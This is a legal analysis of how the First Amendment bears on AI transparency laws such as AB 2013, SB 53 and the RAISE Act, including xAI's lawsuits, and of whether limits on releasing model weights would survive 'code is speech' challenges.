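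The court's discussion of alternatives may be as important for AI safety as its distinction between facts and predictions. The court said that California could cut emissions by regulating them directly, which would restrict speech less than making companies publish climate-risk assessments. By the same reasoning, a state that wants safer models has a stronger case for requiring safety measures than for requiring developers to publish opinions about their models' dangers.

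### xAI's suit and the case against disclosure laws

The Ninth Circuit is considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013, an AI disclosure law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. In July, Swift (2026) described the suit as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. xAI compares the required information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredient label.

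Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI model training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. He thought the law likely regulated commercial speech because the summaries it requires help people compare models. xAI argued that the state wanted to influence what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill and that nothing in the law's text was aimed at steering outputs.

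Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He left open "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win with a fuller record. He declined to consider how the law might apply to systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not shown that it had any such systems.

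xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse him, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A second xAI suit, which IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* dates to April 9, 2026, raises constitutional objections to the Colorado AI Act.

xAI has academic company in opposing compelled transparency. The law professor Eric Goldman filed a brief in *Moody* supporting the platforms' challenge to mandatory disclosures about their editorial decisions. Some judges and businesses would confine *Zauderer* to correcting deceptive commercial speech, though Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position. If the Ninth Circuit ruled broadly for xAI, the consequences could extend to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned.

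The objection is strongest when the state makes a company characterize its own product. A published catastrophic risk assessment contains the developer's opinion about an uncertain future, and a warning label can make the developer repeat the state's contested opinion. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report a fact. If every such duty had to pass strict scrutiny, even ordinary ingredient lists could be struck down, which would be the "First Amendment Lochnerism" that Langvardt criticizes.

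### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fare

The requirements to publish a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses should be fairly easy to defend. Reports of stolen weights or deaths are also mostly factual, and officials need them quickly so they can respond.

The published risk summaries are the most vulnerable to challenge. California can argue that the summaries describe the company's own product, as the emissions reports did, and that the developer chooses its own thresholds and wording. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A challenger can answer that the state defines catastrophic risk and that a developer without a framework must write one, which goes beyond disclosing an existing policy.

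The risk summaries required by SB 53 have a weaker link to commerce than training data disclosures do. Bernal emphasized customers comparing models, whereas SB 53 mainly protects people who may never use the model. The climate ruling helps California because it accepted cutting emissions as a valid reason for disclosure. But California would then want evidence that publishing risk summaries makes models safer, and the law is too new for there to be much. The requirement would probably survive if a court treated the summaries as commercial speech, but it would be at serious risk of being struck down under strict scrutiny.

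Reporting to officials confidentially would reduce the burden on the developer but would not remove the First Amendment issue. The design code's reports were also meant for the state attorney general rather than the public, and the Ninth Circuit still blocked the requirement to write them.

### A worked example: results or judgments

This comparison is an inference from the rulings above and from Langvardt's work on platforms.

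Suppose a state requires developers to publish how many questions they asked a model in a biological weapons test, how many it answered correctly and whether its safeguards were switched on. They must also report each theft of the model's weights. A court would have good reason to treat these disclosures as commercial speech, because they are facts about the company's own product that a business could use when choosing a model. A score under a named method is still a fact, even though someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The rule would be easier to defend if developers could add context and withhold hazardous questions.

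If the state required developers to publish a list of the outputs they consider harmful to society, rank them by severity and explain how they reduce each one, developers would have to take positions on misinformation and hate speech. That is close to what AB 587 and the design code required. Courts would likely apply strict scrutiny, and the state could get much of the same information by asking only for the content rules developers already use. Langvardt's concern for users also weighs against the requirement, because a company that had to defend its rankings in public might make its model refuse more questions to avoid criticism.

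A requirement to disclose whether a model crossed the developer's own danger threshold would fall between these two examples. The developer has to exercise judgment, but it sets the standard and the state does not tell it what to conclude. SB 53's risk summaries are close to this kind of disclosure. A legislature worried about a constitutional challenge could require developers to disclose test results and leave the interpretation to them.

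## Limits on releasing model weights

Under SB 53, a developer that has published its test results still decides whether to release the model. A company that offers a model only through a website can withdraw it later, but it can't recall weights it has posted, because anyone can copy them, run them elsewhere and train away the safeguards. A legislature worried about this would have to regulate the release itself, and the developer would probably answer that weights are code and code is speech. Langvardt has argued against that slogan since 2014, but always about other kinds of code.

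### Langvardt's case against "code is speech"

Langvardt (2014), in *The Replicator and the First Amendment*, imagined a household machine that could make any object from a digital design file. If people downloaded goods instead of buying them in shops, a government that wanted to recall a dangerous cigarette lighter would have to regulate the file. If every design file were speech, a rule against gun files but not toy files would be content-based, and a duty to obtain approval for a design would be a prior restraint. Federal agencies already certify aircraft parts and license pesticides. Langvardt thought it absurd that such controls should become unconstitutional because the product is distributed as data.

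Langvardt also rejected the government's two easiest replies, that people cannot read such files and that the files are merely functional. Cryptographers share source code because it expresses their ideas more exactly than English does, and people often use functional things to speak, including money and loudspeaker trucks. Langvardt sees speech as something a person does, so no object is speech in itself. A book, for example, is not speech when someone uses it as a doorstop. Cody Wilson, a law student who posted plans for a printable pistol, was making a point about the futility of gun control. Langvardt would have applied intermediate scrutiny to Wilson's case and expected him to lose. In Langvardt's view, a collector who downloads the same file just to own the gun is not saying anything and should have no free speech claim.

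By the time of *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016), courts had nearly agreed that code, and almost any flow of data online, is speech. Langvardt worried that this would weaken free speech law, and he did not expect it to stop governments from regulating.

A companion piece, *Remarks on 3D Printing, Free Speech, and Lochner* (2016), gave the example of judges upholding limits on code with a doctrine borrowed from cases on the zoning of adult theaters. The doctrine lets a court treat a content-based law as neutral if the law targets side effects such as crime. A Texas judge applied it to files for 3D-printed guns in 2015, a month after the Supreme Court had, in Langvardt's reading, signaled that it was no longer valid. Langvardt would prefer that courts presume code is not expressive unless someone is plausibly using it to speak.

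In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (2023), Langvardt disputed industry lawyers' claim that a law regulating readable code deserves the same scrutiny as a law regulating novels. One lawyer had argued that New York's moratorium on one method of crypto mining discriminated by content because it spared networks that validate transactions in other ways. Langvardt replied that courts look at the government's purpose. They apply strict scrutiny if officials want to suppress what code communicates to people, and intermediate scrutiny if officials are concerned with what it makes a machine do. By his count, courts had reached the merits of such claims nine times since 2000, and the government had won every time. It had successfully defended bans on software that unlocks copy-protected films and the indictment of an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software to Iran.

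This position is more modest than the one he took in 2016, when he wanted ordinary functional code to get only rational-basis review. The difference would matter for weights because, under intermediate scrutiny, a state would need evidence that open release is dangerous and that its rule does not reach far beyond the danger.

### From encryption to gun files

Langvardt counts *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) as the only case in which a "code is speech" claim has defeated a government policy. A graduate student wanted to go abroad to present a paper on an encryption method he had designed, along with its source code. Federal rules required him to get permission first, and officials could refuse whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit held this to be an unconstitutional prior restraint because the officials had no real standards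 to follow and the government was deliberately slowing progress in cryptography. The court added that much software is surely not expressive. It later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so other judges may find it persuasive but are not bound by it.

A trial court had already ruled the other way in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), where the plaintiff wanted to export a diskette of encryption code with the textbook that discussed it. The judge thought the government was worried about foreigners using the code to hide their messages, not about anything readers might learn from it, and dismissed the free speech claim as "meritless". Langvardt argues that later decisions look much more like *Karn* than *Bernstein*, despite *Bernstein*'s fame. But the judges in the two cases disagreed about the government's purpose even though the export policy was the same and the code was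 similar, so the purpose test is less predictable than the government's winning record suggests.

Wilson went to court too. In 2015 his company, Defense Distributed, sued the State Department for requiring the company to get approval before posting gun files. Von Sohsten recounts in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the files go online during the lawsuit, because nobody could take them back afterwards. The court declined to decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018. A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds. Langvardt mentions the settlement in his crypto article but notes only that the administration had changed.

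The same company then challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. The court rejected the claim that all code is speech. It compared purely functional code to navigational charts. Courts have left these charts outside the First Amendment, even though they convey information, because people use them only as instruments.

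A judge deciding which code is covered should consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The challenger has to supply these facts. Defense Distributed had not said enough about how people used its files or what the files communicated to them, so the court never applied its test to the files.

Gun-control advocates celebrated the ruling in an April 2026 New York Law Journal op-ed, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. The title overstates the ruling, because the court left open whether a better complaint could succeed. But the op-ed quotes the most useful sentence for a state, that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" has no constitutional protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss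 Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson, that technology companies now have a better chance of protection if they can show that their code is expressive. Bloomberg Law's reading is probably better for AI developers, since a well-advised company would not repeat Defense Distributed's mistake.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). In its August petition to the justices, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only if it has additional signs of expressiveness. A ruling for the company would help AI developers, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

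### Where weights differ from gun files

Langvardt would ask what the person releasing the weights was doing. A laboratory that publishes a model so that others can check its findings is taking part in a scientific exchange, much like the student in *Bernstein*, while a company that posts weights to win customers for its other services is distributing a product. Weights look even less like speech than a gun design file does, because a patient reader can at least work out a simple shape from the file's coordinates. That difference would not settle the question for Langvardt, who rejected unreadability as a test in 2014.

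The comparison with guns weakens once someone runs the file, because a 3D printer produces an object and a language model produces language. In his 2016 remarks, Langvardt distinguished between the internet's "mall", where governments may regulate commerce freely, and its "library", where they presumptively may not regulate speech. Downloading a design and printing a hammer still belongs in the mall. But some markets, such as music downloads, are both, and he wrote that courts must treat those as libraries, "more or less immune to regulation". People use language models to read about history and draft letters as well as to run errands. If a court put open models in the mixed group, Langvardt's rule would give them far more protection than gun files. He was not thinking of generative AI when he wrote it, and he might now draw the line elsewhere.

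A state could reply that it is restricting access to the model, not to the text it produces, because users can still get answers from a hosted chatbot. That argument is fair for most users, but weaker for a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company or a researcher who needs to alter the model to study it.

The result of the purpose test depends on which danger the state is trying to prevent. Suppose a state limits release because a model can break into computer networks on its own. The harm comes from what the software does, and the government has a long record of winning such cases. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration duty for sellers of automated trading advice. It reasoned that customers were meant to follow the program's signals mechanically, so the words worked like commands to a machine.

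If a state limits release because it worries that a model will teach someone to make a pathogen, the law looks more like an attempt to keep knowledge from people, because a person has to read the answer, understand it and act on it. That concern troubled the court in *Bernstein*. A legislature would have a stronger case if it justified a release limit by what models can do themselves than by what they can explain.

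Eugene Volokh draws a similar line in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. The government may restrict chemicals that help people make bombs, but the First Amendment seriously constrains its power over chemistry textbooks. He would treat software that makes guns more like the chemicals, although he concedes that many people might find the distinction "gossamer". A capable language model resembles both the textbook and the chemicals, and a state cannot stop its release as one without also stopping its release as the other.

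A bolder argument is that a language model is itself pure speech, whatever anyone later does with it, but this is less persuasive than the argument from users' interest in reading and writing with the model. A developer could point to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. However, a reader can recover the whole novel from its code, while weights contain no fixed text of that kind, apart from passages the model has memorized, and the output depends on what the user asks. The argument from users' interest also doesn't require a court to find that the weights themselves express a message.

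Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, objects to the whole category of functional code. Its *Software is Speech* (2026) argues that publishing software is pure speech, whatever its effects, and that a developer loses that protection only by going beyond publication and taking on "agency, custody, or delegated judgment over the affairs of another". The group adds that lesser protection for functional code has no basis in Supreme Court precedent. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the Supreme Court has never endorsed "code is speech" either, as Langvardt pointed out in 2023, and both parts of the doctrine come from lower courts.

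If applied to AI, Coin Center's distinction between publishing software and exercising delegated judgment would give the most protection to posting model weights, the form of release that is hardest to undo. A company that posted its weights and had no further role would be a publisher. If it ran the same model for customers, it might be exercising delegated judgment, even though it could watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous user. Coin Center can answer that free speech law has always favored publication over control of other people's affairs. Langvardt would be suspicious of the word "publisher". He described crypto ventures that claimed to be only software while insiders held the controlling votes and collected the fees.

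### What a weak speech claim can still achieve

Langvardt warns that weak speech claims can lead courts to read regulators' powers narrowly. His warning rests on two doctrines. Under constitutional avoidance, when a statute has two plausible readings, a court picks the one that does not raise a serious constitutional problem. Under the major questions doctrine, a court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. In either case, a company mainly has to persuade the judge that the constitutional issue is serious.

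Suppose the Commerce Department read a general export-control statute to require a license before anyone posts advanced weights online, on the theory that foreigners could download them. A developer could argue that this reading makes the department a censor of scientific publication, a role Congress never clearly gave it. A court might strike down the requirement on statutory grounds alone, without settling whether weights are speech.

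Langvardt wanted agencies and courts to rebut crypto's claims in terms plain enough for investors to understand. That advice fits AI less well, because judges have better reasons to be unsure about the status of model weights than about crypto's claims. Congress could reduce the risk of a challenge under the major questions doctrine by stating explicitly that an agency may restrict the release of weights, and on what grounds. The doctrine is aimed at federal agencies, so a state legislature that puts the limits in the statute itself faces less risk.

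### A release license and a security rule

Langvardt has not written about either of these two rules, so the results are inferences from his work and the code cases. The first requires a developer to get a license from a state agency before posting the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. The second requires developers to protect stored weights by limiting staff access, encrypting the files and reporting thefts.

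Under Langvardt's early approach, the license would raise no speech issue for an ordinary commercial release, and would resemble the approval of an aircraft part. Researchers who release a model to prove a point about its safeguards could seek an exemption. The Third Circuit's test would probably divide the cases similarly, if the researchers explained in their complaint what they meant to communicate and to whom.

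If a court decided that releasing weights is generally speech, the license would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. A statute that let officials refuse any release they considered "unsafe" would have the same defect as the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. The state would do better to name the danger and the evidence required, such as a model's success in a specified test of attacks on computer networks. It would also have to meet the procedural requirements that the Supreme Court developed for film censorship, which Langvardt set out in 2014. The agency must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the agency must carry the burden of proof. However, officials who run out of time to test a complicated model may refuse its release to be safe.

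Good procedures alone would not make the license constitutional. Courts allow prior restraints only in a few situations, including imminent threats to national security. The state would stress, as the Fifth Circuit did with gun files, that nobody can undo a release. But the same was true of publishing the Pentagon Papers, which the Supreme Court refused to stop in 1971. The state would need specific evidence about the model in question.

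The developer could also propose less restrictive alternatives. Langvardt thought governments would have to control design files because they could not watch millions of home printers. But the largest AI models need expensive hardware that many users rent, so a state could require the companies renting it out to check for dangerous uses. This would do little about small models, which people can run at home, but the license would not cover most of those anyway. A court might uphold a narrow license with firm standards when it is applied to commercial releases. A license that gave officials broad discretion would probably fail if the court treated weights as speech, and researchers would have the best chance of defeating it.

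The security rule is much easier to defend. A company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to say anything with them, and a duty to guard them against thieves regulates conduct, like a duty to lock up dangerous chemicals. The rule should need only a rational basis, and it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny as well. The main risk is careless drafting. A statute that required developers to prevent all public access to their weights would in effect ban open release, and a court would have to treat it much like the license. The legislature could avoid this by ending the duty when a developer chooses to publish, but then the rule would not stop a developer from giving away a dangerous model.
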